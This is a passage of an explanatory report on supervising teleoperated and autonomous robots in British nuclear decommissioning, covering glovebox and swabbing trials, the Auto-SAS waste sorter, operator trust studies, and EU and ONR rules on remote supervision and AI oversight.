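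People who watched the same scene agreed moderately well about which actions drew their eyes, scoring between 0.54 and 0.70 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement). All twelve participants together scored 0.24. This suggests that the robots' behaviour shapes attention at least as much as the watcher's habits do, although every participant saw a different stretch of video. The participants' explanations are less reliable than the eye tracking. One could not tell whether the replay helped them remember or "makes me fake remember".

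The study was very unlikely to detect a vigilance decrement, because eight minutes is short and participants were told to talk aloud to the robots to keep them focused. *Attune* also did not measure whether anyone missed a fault. Researchers could measure this with staged defects like EPRI's, for example by planting the same oil leak in the fifth and eightieth rounds of a month-long trial and counting how many supervisors notice it each time.

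## Robot arms for handling waste at Sellafield and Oldbury

To clear a nuclear site, robots have to inspect it and also pick up, wipe and sort things that nobody has handled for decades. People have operated the arms in every trial at Sellafield and Oldbury so far. Oldbury is due to start testing a system that sorts waste by itself around the middle of 2027.

### Why touching is harder to supervise than looking

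After the robot behind the shielding wall has photographed the gauge, staff may also want a swab from the pipe below it. A swab is a paper filter that a worker wipes over a surface to pick up contamination. The operator has to lower a pad onto the pipe, press, wipe and lift it off.

The pad hides the spot the operator most needs to see. On flat video, a pad two millimetres above the pipe looks the same as one resting on it, but the swab collects nothing unless the pad touches the pipe.

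Once the pad touches the pipe, aiming too low makes it press harder. If the pad compresses by a millimetre for every 5 newtons (roughly the weight of half a kilogram), an operator who aims one millimetre too low presses with 5 newtons, and one who aims three millimetres too low presses with 15, but the video hardly changes. Pressing too lightly may pick up too little dust, so that the pipe seems cleaner than it is, and pressing too hard may tear the filter. The operator may also have to wipe the underside of the pipe without seeing it.

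Mistakes are also more serious than a blurred photograph, which a robot can retake. An arm can't undo a spill, and a pad that brushes the wrong surface carries contamination to the next one. The risk is greatest in a *glovebox*, a sealed box with a window and long gloves fixed into its wall that let a worker handle dangerous material from outside. An arm that swings too far could crack the window or tear a glove and let the contents out.

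### An arm inside an old glovebox

Sellafield has hundreds of redundant gloveboxes, some of them 60 years old, that still hold contaminated pipework, cables and sharp objects. In July 2025, Sellafield Ltd's *RrOBO* announced that a team had fitted and operated a robot arm inside an active glovebox for the first time anywhere. World Nuclear News' *Robotic arm retrofitted to old glovebox at Sellafield* describes the system, ARGO, supplied by AtkinsRéalis, as an arm and platform that staff can insert into an existing box. The team used it in two gloveboxes. Engineers ran the arm remotely while the site's operators gave advice and feedback.

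The arm completed a series of precise tasks, and the boxes stayed sealed throughout. Sellafield Ltd does not list the tasks or give times or errors. It also does not say whether the engineers watched through the window or on camera, or whether the controls let them feel the forces on the arm.

The University of Birmingham describes an older method in which the operator watches the robot through a lead-glass window 1.6 metres thick, with hardly any sense of depth. The operator moves each joint with its own switch and works out from experience where the end of the arm will go. The university calls such methods standard and common in the industry.

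### Hands in gloves against a robot arm

Researchers at UKAEA and the University of Manchester measured how much performance an operator loses by using tele-manipulation instead of gloves (Lopez Pulgarin, Tokatli and colleagues, 2022, *Assessing tele-manipulation systems using task performance for glovebox operations*). Seven people searched the floor of a glovebox for contamination. Six were trained remote-handling operators, about as many as the site had available, and one was a novice.

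The search area measured 30 by 40 cm and was divided into twelve squares. One to four of the squares carried a harmless liquid that sets off a training probe, and the participants did not know how many. They had to move the 0.9 kg probe slowly and close to the floor without letting the two touch, because on a real job a single touch can contaminate or damage the probe. Each person searched four times by hand, wearing protective gloves, and four times with a commercial robot arm that reached in through a glove port. They steered the arm with a haptic controller.

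| Average per search | By hand | With the arm |
|---|---|---|
| Time (seconds) | 96 | 199 |
| Clean squares reported as contaminated | 0.75 | 1.82 |
| Contaminated squares missed | 0 | 0.42 |

The arm also hit the floor significantly more often. The missed squares are the most serious result, since they amount to about two overlooked patches in every five searches. Slow searches and false alarms are more tolerable on a radiation survey.

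Everyone searched by hand first, so any practice effect should have favoured the arm. The operators also sat half a metre from the glovebox and looked straight into it, without a camera or remote link, so a crew working from another building would probably do worse. On the other hand, the test used only one off-the-shelf combination of arm and controller, and the operators were used to JET's MASCOT, whose two pairs of arms have the same shape. Several asked for a controller shaped like the robot.

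Haptic feedback was of limited help. Operators could feel the weight of the probe, but the controller was not sensitive enough for them to feel a light touch on the floor, so they relied on their eyes to avoid collisions. One operator pointed out that the controller resists the hand in the same way whether the arm has hit something in the glovebox or the controller has only reached the end of its own travel.

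The arm also tended to drop suddenly when an operator engaged the controls near the floor. Five of the seven operators had to look away from the glovebox at some point to find a button or check the grip. They rated effort at 12 on average on a 20-point NASA-TLX scale. Their ratings of mental demand and frustration varied too widely to support a conclusion.

All but one of the interviewees would have chosen gloves if radiation were not a concern. The exception found working by hand more exhausting. RAICo's *Remote Handling* also acknowledges that tasks can still be easier by hand than with a teleoperated robot, although RAICo is supporting a national target to halve human activity in hazardous environments before 2030.

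Lopez Pulgarin and colleagues recommend software that holds the probe at a fixed height and angle, avoids collisions, and keeps the arm still when the operator lets go of the controls. The operator would then only have to steer the probe across the floor.

### Swabbing with a haptic controller and with a fingertip

Sellafield's health physics team, which monitors radiation, takes hundreds of swabs a day in contaminated areas. In February 2026, Sellafield Ltd's *New robot swabbing technology trialled for the first time at Sellafield* reported a trial of a swabbing tool on the arm of a Spot robot, in an area containing radioactive material. The trial used blue chalk to simulate a spill of contamination, and Spot brought back a sample.

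People swab with a curving motion that is hard to reproduce, so the operator makes the motion with a haptic controller, and software turns the hand movements into commands for Spot's arm. Swabbing is therefore teleoperated, although Spot walks its rounds by itself. Deon Bulman, who leads the equipment programme, says the haptic feedback allows precise, human-like movement and gives more confidence in the samples. Sellafield Ltd does not say which forces the operator felt, what the camera showed, or how much chalk the swab collected compared with a swab taken by hand.

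In the August 2026 study where a touchscreen halved the time for such a task, the robot controlled the pressure and the operators felt only the glass. A dot marked the operator's finger on the live video, and a ring marked the tool.

On first contact, the arm raises its force from 1 to 10 newtons over one second and measures how far the surface gives way. It uses this measurement to keep the force near 5 newtons, and it turns the tool to lie flat against the surface. The computer controlling this is beside the arm, so a delay on the link affects only the sideways movement. With haptic feedback, a delay can also make the contact force unstable.

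García Cárdenas and colleagues found that wiping was also more accurate with the touchscreen than with the joystick. On a wavy path, operators covered 90.7% of the target with the touchscreen and 84.1% with the joystick. On a rectangle, they covered nearly all of the target with either control, but wiped an area outside it equal to 17.3% of the target with the joystick and 4.2% with the touchscreen. In a contaminated room, wiping outside the target could spread dust onto a clean surface.

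Participants performed worse with the joystick, but a model based on task results and physiological signals estimated that they trusted it slightly more, perhaps because it was familiar. They were not professional operators, and they wiped a flat surface, which is easier than wiping the hidden underside of a pipe. Researchers still need to compare automatic and manual pressure control with the same controller, to separate the benefit of automatic pressure control from that of the controller.

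Touchscreen operators may soon get tactile feedback. *Remote Surfaces at Your Fingertips* (September 2026), a paper from the same European project, uses electrovibration, in which a changing voltage alters the friction a moving fingertip feels on the glass.

### Fuel element debris at Oldbury

Oldbury is a closed nuclear power station in South Gloucestershire. Its vaults hold *fuel element debris*, the material that housed the nuclear fuel. Staff removed it so that the fuel could go to Sellafield for reprocessing. Workers now have to retrieve and sort the debris. According to Government Technology's *Robotics trialled to tackle nuclear waste*, they do this in full protective equipment, reaching over thick walls with gripping tools.

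Nuclear Restoration Services (NRS), which runs the site, is working with RAICo to test teleoperated arms for the job. According to Tomorrow's World Today, the operator has a three-dimensional view, the arm copies the operator's hand movements, and the operator feels resistance when the gripper closes on an object. Of the three site trials, this one has the clearest public description of what the operator sees and feels.

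Resistance at the gripper lets the operator feel that the arm is holding something, but it would not show whether that is one piece or two, or whether a piece is about to crumble. The glovebox results suggest that the three-dimensional view may matter more than feeling the grip, because poor depth perception caused most of the collisions there. Settling the matter would require a comparison with the workers who now reach over the wall, and NRS has not published times or error rates.

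### What 13 experienced operators trust

Such comparisons do not show whether operators would rely on an arm that responds late or does something unexpected. Louca, Vrublevskis and colleagues (2023), in *Elicitation of trustworthiness requirements for highly dexterous teleoperation systems with signal latency*, interviewed 13 experts who regularly use remote arms. Four maintained nuclear reactors, three worked underwater, three disposed of bombs and three were surgeons.

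The researchers scored every feature that came up, giving three points for each "must have", two for each "should have" and one for each "could have", and subtracting three for each "unwanted". They divided each feature's total by the number of people interviewed and called anything above 2 mandatory. Across all four fields, the only requirement to meet that threshold was that the operator have a thorough engineering understanding of what the system can do, where it fails and how it tends to misbehave. An operator with that understanding can explain unexpected behavior and continue to trust the machine. Surgeons were the exception because they rely on the supplier's engineers for this understanding.

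The next priorities were a mix of fixed and movable cameras, training that gradually becomes more realistic and risky, many hours on a reliable system, and monitoring that explains faults. For example, a warning that a motor is overheating is more useful if it adds that the operator is gripping too hard. Force feedback was essential to the nuclear operators, but the underwater and bomb-disposal operators managed without it.

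The nuclear operators' equipment had no noticeable delay, and some nuclear and surgical operators would refuse to use a system that did. But a fault forced one underwater team to work with a varying two-second delay, and after some practice its operators could still replace components and join connectors. So operators who know their machine well can do careful work despite a delay, though more slowly. The underwater team had no haptic feedback, which a delay could have disrupted.

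The nuclear operators accepted automatic movements for bringing an arm close to its target if a second person had checked the program, but they wanted full control from the moment of contact. One operator gave the example of starting a nut on a thread, where "you need to be able to feel that it's going in correctly".

Force feedback can also mislead operators. After turning a camera, they sometimes lost track of which way was down. If they then switched force feedback back on and braced in the wrong direction, the arm could fall, leaving them less than a second to catch it. The sudden drops in the glovebox study were a similar hazard with a different cause.

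These are the opinions of four reactor maintainers, who cannot represent a whole industry, and the researchers judged the priority of each opinion from the conversation. People also tend to trust the methods they trained on. The maintainers' rule that the robot should approach automatically and the operator should control contact manually conflicts with the touchscreen study, in which operators did well while the robot controlled the contact force. The two could be compatible if the robot controls only the pressure and the operator still decides where to wipe and when to stop, but work on a threaded nut is harder to divide this way.

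### Software that changes the operator's commands

RAICo is developing a step between hand control and autonomy. *RAICo tests digital twin robot system for nuclear work* (Salivio, 2026) describes software that can alter an operator's command before the arm carries it out. For example, it can stop the arm from getting too close to a wall or prevent the gripper from releasing an object at the wrong moment. The software can also run behind a training simulator, so trainees use the same controls as on the real arm.

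This directly addresses the collisions in the glovebox study. Robert Howell of RAICo says it also "dramatically reduces the level of training needed", which would let more people use robots. His claim is in some tension with the interviews, in which experienced operators valued understanding the machine above any technical aid.

If an operator tries to open the gripper over a container and nothing happens, the software may have blocked the release, the gripper may have jammed, or the link may have dropped. Each cause calls for a different response, and operators with little training are the least likely to guess the cause correctly. An on-screen message giving the reason for every altered command would help. RAICo could test the software with freeze probes, pausing the task to ask operators why the arm has just stopped.

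### Auto-SAS: sorting without a hand on the controls

The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority (NDA), the public body responsible for cleaning up Britain's old civil nuclear sites, is paying up to £9.5 million for Auto-SAS. AtkinsRéalis and Createc are building the system, which is meant to sort waste by itself. The NDA's *NDA launches pioneering robotics partnership to manage nuclear waste* explains that sensors will categorise each item and robot arms will then grasp it and send it down the right disposal route. At Oldbury, the system will separate low-level waste from the more radioactive intermediate-level waste, and PoliticsHome reports that it will sort fuel element debris from the vaults.

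As a precaution, sites currently treat all mixed waste as belonging to the more hazardous category, which is expensive. The NDA hopes that sorting it could save hundreds of millions of pounds. The savings depend on moving items into the low-level category, so the supervisor's main concern would be an intermediate-level item put there by mistake, rather than the opposite error, which only wastes money.

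The supervisor would have several things to check for each item:

- whether the arm has picked up one object or two stuck together, one of which may shield the other from the sensors;
- whether the radiation reading is clear or close to the boundary between categories;
- whether anything has broken off or fallen on the way;
- whether the item has gone into the container that the record gives.

Nobody could do this attentively for thousands of items, because people's attention fades quickly during a long watch. Spot checks are also weak. Suppose the system sorts 10,000 items, of which 1,000 are intermediate-level, and sends 1% of those the wrong way. Ten wrong items then end up in a container with about 9,000 correct ones. A supervisor who remeasures 100 random items from that container has roughly a 90% chance of finding none of the ten. Measuring every full container with a separate instrument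 might catch more, provided the ten items stood out against the rest. The system could also set doubtful items aside for a person using a teleoperated arm.

The NDA has not said whether Auto-SAS will do either. Its 2024 contract notice, *Autonomous Waste Sorting and Segregation (Auto-SAS)*, requires a factory test, compliance with NRS's safety and design process, and further tests on site, but leaves the detailed requirements to separate tender documents. The notice and the announcements don't specify a permitted error rate or sorting speed, how many people will supervise the system, whether a person will approve each item, or what will happen to objects the software can't identify.

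Development and testing without radioactive material run until August 2027. The active demonstration at Oldbury follows, under a contract that runs to March 2029, according to the notice. During the inactive tests, engineers can plant items whose category they know and count how many are sorted wrongly, which nobody can do with the contents of a vault. But they will have to use stand-ins for radioactivity, as the glovebox researchers did, so the tests will measure how well the arms grasp and place objects better than how well the sensors tell the categories apart.

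## What regulators require of remote supervision

Before Auto-SAS can sort radioactive waste at Oldbury, the company that holds the site's nuclear licence (the *licensee*) has to justify the system's safety to Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). British law sets a goal and leaves the licensee to work out how to reach it. The European Union's rules for self-driving machines are more detailed and specify which commands a remote supervisor may send.

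### The European supervisory function

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), sets the health and safety requirements that manufacturers must meet before they sell a machine in the EU or put it into service. It applies from 20 January 2027, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a notice from EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows workplace risk in Europe.

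The rules on supervision cover *autonomous mobile machinery*, which can travel and work in its area without an operator's constant involvement while keeping all its essential safety functions. Spot on a stored inspection round would probably count, but the PackBots and the Telemax would not, because a person steers them. A separate rule requires remote-controlled machines to stop automatically if the driver loses control, a stop signal arrives, the system detects a fault in a safety-related part, or an expected validation signal does not arrive in time. Quince stopped in a similar way when its cable broke.

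The regulation requires an autonomous machine to have a *supervisory function* "where relevant". It defines this function as remote, "non permanent surveillance" through a device that delivers information or alerts and lets the supervisor give "limited orders". The supervisor may therefore look away between alerts. Designers must also avoid monitoring that requires long periods of concentration.

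Suppose the gauge robot is driving itself behind the shielding wall when its cameras fail. Its laser scanner and radio still work. The clauses on supervision would apply as follows:

| What the regulation requires | The robot without cameras |
|---|---|
| The supervisor receives a "complete and accurate view" of the machine's operation, movement and safe positioning | The laser map gives the robot's position, but may not show the tether or a thin cable on the floor. The robot probably fails this test. |
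| The supervisor can only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state | The supervisor cannot use this function to steer the robot round the corner by hand. |
| These commands work only while the supervisor can see the movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and the protective devices work | Nobody can see the robot directly. If it used the same cameras to detect obstacles, its protective devices have failed too. |
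| The information alerts the supervisor to unforeseen or dangerous situations, present or impending, that need intervention | The loss of the picture should raise an alert. So should a frozen picture, which software has to detect. |
| The machine cannot operate if the supervisory function is inactive | If losing the picture makes the function inactive, the robot stops where it is. |

The condition that the supervisor must see the robot causes the most trouble. Taken literally, it disables the stop command along with the others as soon as the supervisor loses sight of the robot. Other requirements soften this. An emergency stop must work at all times and in every mode, and the robot's own control system must perform the safety functions by itself, so the robot should still halt for any obstacle its laser scanner can detect. But the supervisor also loses the command a blind robot needs most,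 which is to move to a safe position.

Much depends on whether a live laser map counts as seeing the robot "indirectly", a word the regulation does not define. There is some practical support for counting it, since TEPCO's operators brought the 22-metre arm back through a mock-up with every camera off. A good model can therefore be enough for a retreat along a known path.

The rule about inactive supervision suits a warehouse, where a stopped machine is usually safe and somebody can walk over to restart it, but neither is true behind the wall. The rule also fits poorly with Spot's work at Culham, where it could finish a round without a network. On a strict reading, Spot would have to stop wherever it lost contact, where a supervisor has the least chance of restarting it. A manufacturer could reply that surveillance need not be permanent, so a short gap doesn't make the supervisory function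 inactive.

Manufacturers might also try to avoid the requirement for a supervisory function by arguing that it is not relevant when there is nobody behind the wall for the robot to run over. The requirements apply only where the corresponding hazard exists, and the regulation defines a hazard as a potential source of injury or damage to health. However, the robot could still injure the workers who have to go in if it gets stuck.

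The regulation also exempts machinery used in a nuclear installation, but only if complying might undermine the installation's nuclear safety. An ordinary inspection robot in a French power station would therefore normally have to comply. The licensee might have a case for exemption if, for example, a robot that stopped on losing contact could block access to emergency equipment.

Sellafield and Fukushima Daiichi are outside the EU, so the regulation does not govern robots there, although a manufacturer that sells the same model in the EU must still meet it. Unlike the rest of the United Kingdom, Northern Ireland is subject to the regulation under the Windsor Framework, the post-Brexit trade agreement, according to a document published by the Northern Ireland Assembly. A robot supplied for a substation in Belfast would therefore have to meet the rules on supervision.

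### When the AI Act's oversight duty arrives

Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act also requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can understand their limits, override them and stop them. Until July 2026, the law was due to apply this human oversight duty directly to AI that performs safety functions in machinery.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery to a list of products to which only a few articles of the AI Act apply, because the Act overlapped with EU machinery law. Article 14, which requires human oversight, is not one of those articles.

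The human oversight duty should return through the Machinery Regulation. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, which reproduces the relevant articles, explains that the European Commission must add requirements that reflect those for high-risk AI, including human oversight. These must apply by 2 August 2028. An autonomous robot sold in early 2027 will therefore have to meet the rules on the supervisory function, but not yet an AI oversight duty.

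Even then, the duty will cover only AI that serves as a safety component or is itself a regulated product. The Omnibus excludes AI that only adds convenience or efficiency, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The duty would probably cover software that detects people in Spot's path, but not software that reads a gauge, unless someone relied on the reading for their safety.

The AI Act may also cover a few robots through its separate list of high-risk uses, which includes safety components in the supply of electricity. The full oversight duty applies to these uses from 2 December 2027. AI on a substation robot might qualify if the grid company depended on it to keep the supply safe.

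The Commission will have to reconcile the AI Act, under which a supervisor must be able to override the system, with the Machinery Regulation, under which the supervisor can start the machine, stop it or send it somewhere safe. EUROGIP notes that the effect of the change will depend on how the Commission words the new requirements.

### How a British licensee justifies a robot

Britain has no equivalent list of permitted commands for robots on nuclear sites. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) explains that the law mostly sets out what licensees must achieve. The licensee writes a *safety case*, a documented, evidence-based argument that the risks are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). This means the licensee must take a further precaution unless its cost would be grossly out of proportion to the risk it removes. The safety case has to cover the whole life of the plant. The licensee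 remains legally accountable even when a contractor supplies the robot.

In a 2024 policy paper, ONR describes its framework as technology-neutral and applies the same principles to AI as to any other technology. It also welcomes the use of AI to support robots in hazardous environments. But Boydon, Hewish and Lawler (2022), in *The Regulatory Challenges Of Licensing Innovation In The UK Nuclear Industry*, point out that ONR cannot accept lower safety standards, so a company with an unusual design has to find another way to justify it.

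Safety cases often have a structure of claims, arguments and evidence. ONR's 2026 project used three main claims, which for the gauge robot might look like this:

1. **The requirements are well defined.** The robot must not hit the pipe below the gauge or block the corridor, and the team must be able to get it back.
2. **The robot meets them now.** The evidence might include trials in a copy of the corridor, some of them with the cameras covered.
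3. **The robot will go on meeting them.** The licensee plans for ageing cameras, software updates and changes in the corridor itself.

A licensee's safety argument can rely on the supervisor. If the licensee claims that a person will stop the robot before it hits a pipe, it needs evidence that supervisors notice the danger in time, not just that one is present. Planted faults and freeze probes could provide some of that evidence.

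### Four robots in Manchester

*Scoping Certifiable Autonomous Nuclear Robotics* (Luckcuck, 2019) reports on an April 2019 workshop in Manchester about how to get permission for autonomous robots at British nuclear sites. ONR sent six people. Licensees, suppliers and researchers first discussed the hazards of four systems as they were, then imagined the same systems with more autonomy.

| System | What the robot did by itself | How designers limited the harm |
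|---|---|---|
| UKAEA's MASCOT arms | Returned to a "home" position | Kept people away from the arms |
| National Nuclear Laboratory's laser cutter | Planned a cut between two points the operator chose | Interlocks kept people out, and the laser fired only towards a reinforced plate |
| Sellafield's laser cutter | Scanned a waste item, planned the cut and could carry it out from start to finish | Nobody could enter in normal operation, and a "fuse curtain" cut the power if the beam strayed |
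| Atomic Weapons Establishment's glovebox arm | Nothing | Controls on access to the box, and a control system meant to stop the operator breaking the box |

Three of the four therefore had some autonomy, although MASCOT's amounted to a single movement.

With more autonomy, the laser cutters could choose where to start and finish a cut as well as the path between. Engineers would then need a correct and detailed description of the task, because they would have nothing else to check the robot's choices against. The participants suggested starting with software that only recommends a cut. A person would still make the cut, so the engineers could find mistakes in the description before the robot acted on them.

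The difficulty for MASCOT was that its environment changed. Heat and plasma forces can warp the inside of a fusion machine, so an arm that planned its movements from an old map could hit a wall. An autonomous MASCOT would have to detect such changes, whereas an operator watching the cameras may notice them without looking for them.

The glovebox arm was too strong, the opposite of the problem most of the robots at Fukushima had. Designers built gloveboxes for human hands, and a robot arm can hit the wall much harder. Because this risk also exists under teleoperation, the safeguards in this case had to come before any autonomy.

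Participants thought even a fully autonomous robot should keep remote control as a backup, along with a way to remove the robot and an automatic power cutoff. An independent monitoring system could call a skilled operator when an error was about to occur, so nobody would have to watch every movement. This saves labour but gives the operator less practice, and the people who step in would face the out-of-the-loop problem.

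Almost all the safeguards discussed at the workshop were physical. Most licensees assumed software would fail and made no safety claims for it. Luckcuck, whose laboratory develops ways to verify autonomous software, argues that this has to change because even a remote-controlled robot depends on its software. He would keep the interlocks and add verified software. Participants also described a stand-off in which people believed licensees did not want autonomy and ONR would not readily permit it. Luckcuck thought this had stalled even partly autonomous systems until shortly before the workshop.

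### ONR's position since the workshop

ONR has since tested its approach in *regulatory sandboxes*, in which regulators and companies work through a realistic proposal before anyone applies for permission. *Pilot of a regulatory sandbox on artificial intelligence in the nuclear sector* (ONR and Environment Agency, 2023) describes a sandbox on a robotic glovebox for highly radioactive material. The group considered one arrangement in which an operator steered the arms and the AI used haptic feedback to prevent collisions, and another in which the AI did the work while a person supervised remotely.

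The group did not think anyone could yet quantify the AI's reliability. Where a failure could have serious consequences, the report therefore recommends setting the AI's probability of failure to 1, meaning that designers assume it will fail and must rely on the rest of the system to keep people safe.

For the autonomous version, the most important change was to replace the glovebox with a containment that could withstand the worst forces the arm could exert in a fault. Another option was to weaken the arm. The group also wanted a way to replace safety-related parts such as cameras, a need that TEPCO's crew met the following year. A conventional program could check each movement before the arm made it.

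In this design, if the AI fails, the system puts itself in a safe state, indicates the fault clearly and gives the supervisor enough time to decide whether to reassess, recover or repair. The supervisor does not have to stop the arm while it is moving.

The sandbox also affects how a licensee can prove that a robot is ready. Small changes in lighting or temperature can alter an AI system's performance, so factory tests may not be enough and some testing may have to be done on site. The possible need for on-site testing matters for Auto-SAS, whose developers plan to do their inactive testing before the equipment reaches Oldbury. The group recommended freezing the software after training, because a system that kept learning could conflict with licence conditions on modifying plant and on operating instructions.

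In September 2025, ONR announced that it had won more than £260,000 for a second project, this time on AI that interprets images and classifies data (ONR, 2025). It published the results in May 2026 (ONR, 2026). One of the two examples was sorting intermediate-level from low-level waste, the job planned for Auto-SAS, and Sellafield Ltd and Nuclear Restoration Services took part. Both examples used software that performs a single task and does not learn after training.

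The 2026 report finds no fundamental reason these proposals would be incompatible with existing regulation, but approval would depend on the detailed design. It also covers the people involved in more detail than the 2023 report did. Operators should understand what the AI is for and how it fails, so that they can recognise odd behaviour. A safety case must consider whether years of relying on AI will erode people's skills and situation awareness. This matters most where a person makes the final decision or has to take over when the AI is unavailable, as most supervisors of remote robots do.

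A separate research report that ONR commissioned, published in April 2026, is more cautious. It found that there is not yet a suitable way to assure AI whose failure would have significant consequences, and that there are significant challenges where workers interact with AI. It still concluded that AI could work in many nuclear applications if designers combined it with other technology. A route map that ONR commissioned (2026) rates the risk of a deployment by its level of autonomy and the consequences of failure.

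ONR wants industry to move gradually towards applications with more autonomy and more serious consequences, and in its corporate plan for 2026/27 it promises to be less risk-averse. Neither sandbox report is a formal regulatory position, and an independent team will assess any real application. ONR has become more encouraging since 2019, but its technical advice remains close to what licensees said in Manchester about assuming that the software will fail.

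### Relying on a person or limiting the harm

A robot's designers can rely on a person to notice trouble and act, or they can limit the harm the robot can do. Limits include a low top speed, a barrier, an automatic stop and a safe resting position.

The best argument for relying on a person is that people can deal with things nobody foresaw. JET's operators, for example, eventually found the leftover piece of weld that was blocking a tile, a problem no designer had planned for. Adding a supervisor to an old site is also easier than adding new containment. The 2023 sandbox report acknowledges that some technical controls might be hard to retrofit, and participants in Manchester worried about the cost of altering old buildings.

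A supervisor needs a good picture, a working link, enough attention and enough time, and a single fault can remove several of these at once. Suppose a robot is drifting at half a metre per second towards a pipe one metre away. If the supervisor takes four seconds to notice and press stop, and the link adds another second, the robot would travel 2.5 metres before stopping, so even an alert supervisor would be too late.

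A speed limit of five centimetres per second would reduce that distance to 25 centimetres. If nobody noticed at all, the robot would hit the pipe with a hundredth of the energy, because it would be moving at a tenth of the speed and energy is proportional to the square of speed. But a 20-metre corridor would take nearly seven minutes instead of 40 seconds.

Engineers can also test a limit before the robot goes in. They can hit a copy of the containment with the arm's full force and see whether it holds. A supervisor who reacts well in ten trials might still be distracted in the eleventh. The European Union's regulation puts such limits ahead of supervision. Manufacturers must first design hazards out, then add protective measures, and only then warn users about the remaining risks. The regulation treats emergency stops as a backup to other safeguards.

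Limits fail when designers did not foresee the harm. A containment that withstands every expected blow may not withstand a sharp tool later fitted to the arm. Limits also do little about errors that are not physical. Auto-SAS could put an item in the wrong container while its arm moved slowly and gently inside its barrier.

Stopping is also safe only if the robot can safely stay where it is. Quince stopped as its engineers intended and never came out. A robot that stops while holding a fragile container may be in more danger the longer it waits, and workers who go in to fetch it face the hazard the robot was meant to spare them. The Manchester participants raised this problem for every system. Designers of a robot for a closed room therefore need to consider recovery when choosing where it will stop, for example by having it back out along its route before it shuts down.

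The 2023 sandbox's combination seems the most promising. Physical limits and automatic stops handle the sudden and irreversible harms, and the person decides what to do once the robot is still. People are better suited to this than to watching for hours for an emergency that lasts seconds. The licensee also has to show how the supervisor will see the site after a stop, because a camera failure can both trigger the stop and leave the supervisor unable to see how to get the robot out.
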